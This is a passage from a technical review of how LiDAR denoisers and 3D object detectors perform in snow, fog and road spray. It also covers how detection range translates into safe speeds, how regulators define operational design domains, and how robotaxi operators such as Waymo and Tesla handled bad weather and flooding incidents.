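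Several choices made this test easier for a filter than the one on STF. Gupta and colleagues tuned the filters to the number of laser channels. They used the lenient nuScenes metric, so a car that has lost some of its outline can still count as found. They also excluded every labelled or predicted box with fewer than ten points, so the pedestrian with seven points at 40 m would not have affected the score.

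### Learned filters in road spray

Neural-network denoisers do better than rule-based ones in spray. In *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) used several denoisers to filter scans before passing them to PointPillars, SECOND and CenterPoint. The test scans come from SemanticSpray, in which the test car follows another vehicle over a wet surface at 50 to 130 km/h. The spray can make a detector report vehicles that don't exist.

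The detectors had been trained on nuScenes, whose LiDAR also has 32 channels but is mounted in a different place on the car. Piroli and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on 112 spray-free scans from the new recordings, mixed with a quarter of the nuScenes training set, so that errors caused by this difference would not be blamed on spray. Fine-tuning raised the average AP on the spray scans from 63.8 to 88.8, about ten times the gain that the best filter added afterwards.

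| Filter | Average AP after fine-tuning | Change | Runtime of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79 | – | – |
| DSOR | 79.73 | −9.1 | 72 ms |
| WeatherNet | 90.08 | +1.3 | 4 ms |
| Particle-VoxelNet | 90.37 | +1.6 | 409 ms |
| AWNet | 91.19 | +2.4 | 15 ms |

AWNet and PointPillars together take about 31 ms, which is fast enough even for 20 scans a second. AWNet improves detection by 2.1 points within 25 m of the car but by only 0.2 points beyond that. The learned filters had an advantage over DSOR because they were trained on SemanticSpray, whereas DSOR's rule was designed for snow.

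The experiment also tests Park and Shim's claim about recall. Piroli and colleagues varied AWNet's threshold so that it kept 99%, 95% or 90% of the good points. In spray, at least, the detectors did best at 99%, with an average AP of 91.19. Keeping 95% or 90% removed more spray but lowered the average AP to 90.21 and 89.87 respectively. Piroli and colleagues explain that the filter had begun to delete points on vehicles, and perhaps parts of the road that help a detector locate them.

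Removing phantom vehicles after detection worked slightly better than removing spray before it. Piroli and colleagues discarded every box with no radar echo inside it or within a small margin around it, which raised the average AP to 92.28. Adding AWNet to this check added only 0.04 points, so most of the filter's benefit probably came from preventing phantoms. The radar check is risky in a city, however, because it might discard a correct box around a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Dreissig and colleagues note that radar is poor at detecting static objects.

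All of this evidence comes from a simple scene with one vehicle ahead and no pedestrians. The ground-truth boxes came from a detector, VoxelNeXt, and a tracking program instead of human annotators. If spray kept VoxelNeXt from detecting a vehicle for long enough, that vehicle would have no ground-truth box, and the test would not count it as missed.

### Letting the detector ignore the weather

The alternative is to leave the weather points in and train the detector to ignore them. Vattem, Sebastian and Lukic (2022) did this in *Rethinking LiDAR Object Detection in adverse weather conditions*, using real and synthetic weather noise, according to Gupta and colleagues. The argument for this approach is that a detector given the full scan has all the information a denoiser has, and more context. It can treat a doubtful point as weak evidence of a car, whereas a denoiser has to either keep the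 point or delete it. The STF results fit this view, since training on simulated snow helped all seven detectors in heavy snow and DROR harmed all seven.

Piroli and colleagues defend filtering by pointing out that retraining a detector is expensive, and may be impossible if a supplier delivers it as a finished product. A filter works with the detector as it is, and the vehicle can switch the filter off in dry weather. They also warn that training on noisy scans may reduce accuracy in clear weather. This objection is weaker, because training on the simulated snow of Hahner and colleagues barely changed clear-weather scores and sometimes improved them.

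The benefit of filtering may also depend on the amount of snow. In the tests in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, filtering clearly helped only on WADS-3D, the dataset with the denser clutter. The detectors tested on CADC seem to have tolerated the snow there without being trained to ignore it, since Yang and Bos had filtered the training scans.

A denoiser may also use information that the detector does not. When Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the intensities of all points, or set them all to the same value, their PointPillars detector scored almost the same. It evidently made little use of intensity, although low intensity is one of the best signs that a point is a snowflake rather than a solid surface. A detector trained on snowy scans might learn to use that sign, but one trained in clear weather is unlikely to.

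Recent work has done little to settle the dispute because it mostly tests denoisers and detectors separately. Park and Shim's 2026 paper has no detection test. Gupta and colleagues measured 4DenoiseNet's accuracy on points but put only rule-based filters in front of their detector, and Yang and Bos also used a rule-based filter. Zhao and colleagues connected their network to others, but those label points rather than draw boxes. The 2023 spray experiment therefore remains the most direct evidence of how learned denoisers affect detection, but it included no snow or fog.

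*DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) avoids the choice by training one network to both mark weather points and detect objects. It correctly classifies more than 99.7% of the weather points in simulated snow, rain and fog, but such scores may mean little on a real road, as 4DenoiseNet's collapse on WADS shows. A simpler compromise would be to give an existing detector the denoiser's score for each point as an extra input. This would flag suspect points without removing any, although the detector would need retraining.

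### When filtering pays

A filter improves detection when removing the weather points helps the detector more than losing real points harms it. A rough estimate from the STF averages is that a filter that removed snow as effectively as DROR but did a quarter of the damage would raise the detection score by about 1.7 points in heavy snow, make no net difference in light snow and lower the score by 0.9 points in clear weather. Even a much better filter than DROR should therefore run only when there are enough weather points to justify it.

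The vehicle would have to count those points as it drives and switch the filter on when the count exceeds a threshold. Developers can choose the threshold using validation drives, but each sensor needs its own, because two LiDARs can record very different numbers of false points in the same weather. Gupta and colleagues knew of no driver-assistance or autonomous system that detects the weather and adapts its processing in this way.

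A denoiser that relies on the distance between points is more likely to remove points on real objects when the sensor has fewer laser channels, because those points lie farther apart and look more like isolated snowflakes. Gupta and colleagues doubled the angle that sets DROR's search radius when they moved from 64 channels to 32. The wider radius protects sparse objects but also gives each snowflake more neighbours, so more snow remains. A low-resolution sensor therefore needs either a shorter filtering range or a denoiser that uses more than the distance between points.

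The value of a filter also depends on how the detector was trained. A learned filter is most worth using when the detector was trained only on clear weather and the team can't retrain it. A detector already trained on snowy scans has less to gain, and filtered scans may differ from its training data. If a team can retrain and still wants to filter, it should run the same filter on the training scans, including the clear ones, so that the detector learns to recognize cars with some points missing.

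No published comparison covers all these combinations, but a team can run one by training two versions of its detector, one on unfiltered scans with simulated weather and the other on the same scans after filtering. It should test each version on clear, light-snow and heavy-snow drives, with the filter on and off, and report results for cars and pedestrians separately in each distance band. The pedestrian scores beyond 30 m are the most important to check, and the test should include pedestrians with fewer than ten LiDAR points because a filter is most likely to erase them.

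## Using the results to decide when a vehicle may drive

Operators and regulators have to decide in which weather a vehicle may drive, and how fast. This depends on how far ahead the vehicle reliably detects what is in its path, and whether it can stop within that distance. They cannot set weather or speed limits from AP, which researchers devised to rank detectors on a benchmark.

### What AP leaves out

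AP treats all objects of a class alike, so a car parked in a side street 60 m away counts as much as one standing in the vehicle's own lane. Averaging AP over several classes gives each object in a rarer class more weight, regardless of how important it is to detect. STF's dense-fog test set has 1,186 cars and 28 cyclists, so finding one more cyclist changes cyclist recall as much as finding 42 more cars changes car recall. With a different set of recordings, each cyclist might count for less.

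A vehicle reacts at one or a few confidence thresholds, while AP combines the results at all thresholds, so two detectors with equal AP can differ greatly at the threshold that triggers the brakes. A LiDAR that delivers ten scans a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a phantom obstacle in one scan out of 10,000 could mean three or four false alarms an hour. At that rate, the 786 scans in STF's dense-fog set would probably contain no phantom obstacles.

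The most serious omission from recall and AP is how misses are distributed over time. Suppose a detector has 90% recall for pedestrians in each scan. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses someone in five consecutive scans, which take half a second, is one in 100,000. If the misses all concern the same people, such as those in dark coats, it misses one pedestrian in ten for the whole approach. Fog and dark coats persist from scan to scan, while snowflakes move, so a given loss of AP is probably more dangerous in fog than in snow.

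AP also does not reflect the direction of an error. A box 1 m too close has the same IoU as a box 1 m too far away, but the first makes the vehicle brake slightly early, while the second reduces its safety margin by 1 m.

### From detection range to speed

A vehicle travelling at speed v needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a road with good grip and 2.5 m/s² on a slippery one. Ice can be worse.

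| Speed | Stopping distance, good grip | Stopping distance, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11.1 m | 18.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 26.2 m | 45.5 m |
| 80 km/h | 60.5 m | 109.9 m |

Snow shortens the distance at which a vehicle can detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. In STF's heavy snow, PV-RCNN's AP for cars is 65 within 30 m, 36 between 30 and 50 m, and 8 beyond that. With good grip, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can stop within 30 m. On a slippery road it has to detect the obstacle at about 45 m, where AP is 36. At 80 km/h, even with good grip, it has to detect the obstacle from more than 50 m away, where AP is 8.

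The detector's score beyond 50 m is low partly because the strict IoU threshold counts a detection only if its box matches the car almost exactly. Even in clear weather, the same detector scores only 10.5 at that range. Braking requires only knowing that something solid is in the lane, so the score does not mean that the vehicle misses 92% of cars beyond 50 m. A team can use the distance bands to decide which ranges to examine more closely, but it needs a different measurement to determine how often the vehicle fails to detect an obstacle.

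That measurement is the distance from which the vehicle detects an obstacle and keeps detecting it. Solving the formula for speed turns it into a limit:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

In the four-sensor test in the French fog chamber, none of the LiDARs could detect a bright board 25 m away once visibility fell below 40 m. A reliable range of 25 m would allow a vehicle to drive at up to 49 km/h with good grip and 36 km/h on a slippery road. If the vehicle could detect a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 15 m, the limits would drop to 36 and 27 km/h. These limits apply only if the obstacle is stationary. An oncoming car or a child running into the road leaves less distance for stopping.

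The half-second has to cover every step from the laser pulse to braking. A tracker that needs three consecutive detections to confirm an object uses 0.2 to 0.3 s, and a denoiser that takes 50 ms uses another 10% of the half-second. The delay may be longer in bad weather because an object that is detected only intermittently takes longer to confirm.

A team should report the distance by which the vehicle has detected, say, 99% of pedestrians, because half of them may be detected only at distances shorter than the average. Showing with 95% confidence that the vehicle misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss, since a vehicle that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each level of visibility needs its own 300 encounters, and neighbouring scans of the same person count as one. To decide whether the vehicle may drive, the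 team also needs the number of false braking events per hour and the road's grip that day.

In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked Tesla for data of this kind as part of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA 2026). The agency wanted the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility for each figure where known. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how long after that it alerts the driver. Tesla's system uses cameras, but a team using LiDAR needs the same figures. However, the greatest distance is a best case, and a safe speed depends on the distance at which detection rarely fails.

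### The conditions a system is approved for

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive, including roads, speeds, times of day and weather. Early systems had crude limits. Zhang and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stopped running whenever rain or snow kept its windscreen wipers going continuously. General Motors prohibited the use of Super Cruise, its motorway assistant, in rain, sleet, fog, ice or snow. Anyone can tell when a vehicle has reached either of these limits.

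Two international standards help developers set finer limits. ISO 34503 (2023) defines common terms for describing an operational design domain, and it classes weather and airborne particles as environmental conditions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, as when fog degrades the output of a working LiDAR. Developers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, such as dense fog or spray, in which a sensor's known weakness leads to dangerous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard sets a minimum AP or a minimum visibility.

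UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a system with a top speed of 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m. The manufacturer must also have a strategy, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, for conditions that shorten the range. By the formula above, stopping from 60 km/h takes 36 m with good grip and 64 m on a slippery road. The minimum range therefore leaves a 10 m margin with good grip but is 18 m too short on a slippery road. A system that only just meets the minimum has to slow down when the road is slippery, even if the air is clear.

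In the European Union, weather limits are part of a system's legal approval. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains that Regulation 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in its definition of the operational design domain. When the vehicle reaches the limits of this domain, it must perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over and stopping. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, plans to open in Munich in late 2027, but no approval yet covers winter driving in Bavaria. In the United States, the operator largely decides in which weather its vehicles may drive, and the federal agency can investigate or press for a recall when something goes wrong.

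Under either system, the limit has to be stated in a quantity the vehicle can measure. STF grades snow by a count of weather points, so a detector's score in STF's "heavy" snow can't justify a limit stated in metres of visibility. A developer has to repeat the tests with the limit expressed in the quantity the vehicle will monitor on the road.

### Noticing that the LiDAR is degraded

The share of points that a denoiser marks as weather is an obvious quantity to monitor, since the denoiser may be running anyway. However, every denoiser also marks some real points. Piroli and colleagues suggest setting their network's threshold so that it classifies, for example, 95% of good points correctly. A monitor based on that setting would report 5% weather points on a dry day. If f is the share of good points that the denoiser marks wrongly, r the share of weather points that it catches and q the share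 of all points that it marks, the true share is

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

If a filter wrongly marks 5% of non-weather points as weather (f), correctly marks 95% of weather points (r) and marks 8% of all points (q), only 3.3% of the points come from weather. The value of f also changes with the surroundings, because bare trees produce more wrong marks than walls, so a small q is weak evidence of fog or snow.

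Even an exact count of false points can be misleading, because a LiDAR that removes most of them internally could output a clean scan while fog halves its range.

A vehicle can measure lost range more directly by checking how strongly familiar objects return the laser pulse. Suppose its map contains two traffic signs. The one 20 m away returns 60% of its usual echo, and the one 60 m away returns 30%. A dirty sensor window weakens both by the same factor W, while fog weakens the farther one more:

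W × exp(−2α × 20) = 0.6 and W × exp(−2α × 60) = 0.3

Dividing one equation by the other gives exp(−80α) = 0.5, so α is 0.0087 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m. W is then 0.85. The vehicle is in thin fog and has a slightly dirty window, and washing would fix only the window. The method needs clean, dry signs and intensities proportional to echo power, which many sensors do not provide. Snow sticking to the farther sign would look like fog, so a practical version would combine measurements from many objects.

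Neural networks can also assess a whole scan. Piroli and colleagues mention an earlier network that scores how much rain has degraded a scan and another that classifies the weather and the road surface. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* uses a network to estimate how likely it is that a scan's features come from normal weather, and applies a correction for bad weather only when that score falls below a threshold. A low score shows that the scan looks unusual, which could also happen because the vehicle has entered an unfamiliar kind of street. The score can be used to switch on a filter, but it is not enough to set a speed because it doesn't measure how far the vehicle can see.

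A monitor that averages the LiDAR's range over five seconds may detect a fog bank only when the vehicle is deep inside it, because a vehicle doing 80 km/h travels 111 m in that time. A sensible rule would be to slow down as soon as the range drops and to speed up again only after the range has recovered and stayed steady for a while.

Once a vehicle detects that its lidar range has dropped, it can slow down to match, leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, rely more on other sensors or avoid fast roads. If that isn't enough, it has to stop or hand over to a human driver. Stopping in fog is risky too, because drivers behind may not see the stationary car in time. Heinzler and colleagues warn that a vehicle may also stop unnecessarily if it misclassifies water drops as an obstacle.

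American regulators are investigating what happens when such monitoring fails. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to take over when it can't cope. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne particles, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

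NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency has not reached a final conclusion. The nine crashes don't show how well a LiDAR would have performed, and a crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven in such conditions. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. But the case does show that testing a detector in fog is not enough, because the system must also recognise the fog early enough for someone to act.

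### Adding radar and cameras

Radar passes through fog and snow far better than laser light, so many recent detectors combine radar with LiDAR. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection* tests several of them on K-Radar, a dataset with LiDAR and *4D radar*, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. The detectors were trained on data from normal weather, rain and sleet, and fog and snow appeared only in the test data. RTNH uses only radar, while L4DR and DCDA, the paper's proposed method, use both sensors. DCDA adds a network that takes the LiDAR and radar features and corrects the LiDAR features towards what they would be in normal weather.

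| Detector | AP from above: normal | Fog | Heavy snow | AP in 3D: normal | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH | 35.6 | 72.4 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| L4DR | 68.3 | 81.3 | 31.7 | 44.7 | 36.7 | 21.9 |
| DCDA | 68.4 | 88.8 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 41.9 | 26.3 |

In bird's-eye view, all three detectors score higher in fog than in normal weather. The foggy recordings must show easier scenes, so it is safer to compare detectors within a column. In heavy snow, L4DR scores no higher than radar alone in bird's-eye view, which suggests that its LiDAR adds almost nothing to locating cars on the road. L4DR still scores higher than radar in 3D, where height matters and radar is weak. DCDA scores about four points higher than L4DR on both measures, but a score of 26 is still low.

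DCDA's advantage shrinks as the test conditions become less familiar. It beats the better of two rival detectors by an average of 5.2 points in unfamiliar kinds of weather, 3.0 at unfamiliar severities and 1.8 when both are unfamiliar. The last two tests use simulated weather, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The table also has no LiDAR-only detector, so it doesn't show how much the radar adds.

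Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same one 1% of the time. If fog makes them fail together, that can rise to as much as 10%. In Ritter's foggy scene, for example, neither sensor could detect pedestrians 30 m away. Radar is a more useful addition in fog, but it has trouble with stationary objects, and slush on the bumper can cover it.

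A fusion network must also learn how much to rely on each sensor. One trained mostly in clear weather, where the LiDAR is usually right, may continue to rely on it in snow. Relying too much on the radar is also risky, and DCDA includes measures to limit the harm from misleading radar signals. A team should therefore test its system with each sensor degraded in turn, and then with the camera and LiDAR degraded together.

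### What robotaxi operators said and did

Operators have published many claims about driving in bad weather but very few measurements. In *Creating an all-weather Driver*, Waymo (2025) claimed that its vehicles already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. To prepare for snow, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy parts of New York State, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. It described heated sensors that clean themselves, software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice, and automatic changes to speed and braking on slippery roads. It gave no detection ranges, crash rates or visibility limits.

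A system can learn a great deal from tens of thousands of miles of driving, but that distance is too short to prove much about its safety. Driving 50,000 snowy miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less often than once in about 17,000 miles. Waymo did not say how many of the miles its vehicles drove without a human at the wheel. When it began driving in Minneapolis that November, Waymo (2025) spoke of "great strides" in heavier snow but again gave no figures.

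Denver was supposed to provide more experience with snow, but Metzger reported in the local weekly *Westword* that the robotaxis arrived just before the city's hottest and driest winter in nearly a century and encountered hardly any. *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Denver would be among the next cities to get the service, which has since opened there. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to TNW, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. Waymo did not say whether its cars would carry passengers in snow, only that they would stop safely if conditions became too bad.

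Companies tend to decide for each storm whether their vehicles will drive. Before severe winter weather reached Atlanta in January 2026, a Waymo spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the company would "adjust our operations accordingly". Waymo had not changed its service by that Friday afternoon. May Mobility, whose minivans there carried a standby operator, was also waiting to see how the weather developed. Neither company said how much ice or snow, or how little visibility, would make it stop service.

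A vehicle can detect a weather hazard and still make the wrong decision about whether to drive through it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. A better detector would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 of its driverless systems.

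Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep vehicles off fast roads when those roads might flood, while it worked on a permanent solution. The company told Transport Topics (2026) that it was also refining its operations during intense rain.

Seven months later, flooding stopped the service in another city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported on 18 November that several vehicles had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms that Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area that day. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes another pause, from 23 November, which Waymo began in advance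 because storms were forecast. A forecast gives only a rough idea of conditions on any one street, but it lets an operator bring its vehicles back before they have to stop in traffic.

This winter may offer a comparison between sensors. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla, which uses only cameras, and Waymo, which uses cameras, radar and LiDAR, are both bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. A fair comparison would need the miles each fleet drove at each level of snowfall, on which roads and at what speeds, how often a human had to help, and how many hours the vehicles were parked because of the weather. Crash counts alone would not show which approach copes better with snow, because a company that parks its fleet whenever it snows would have no crashes in snow.
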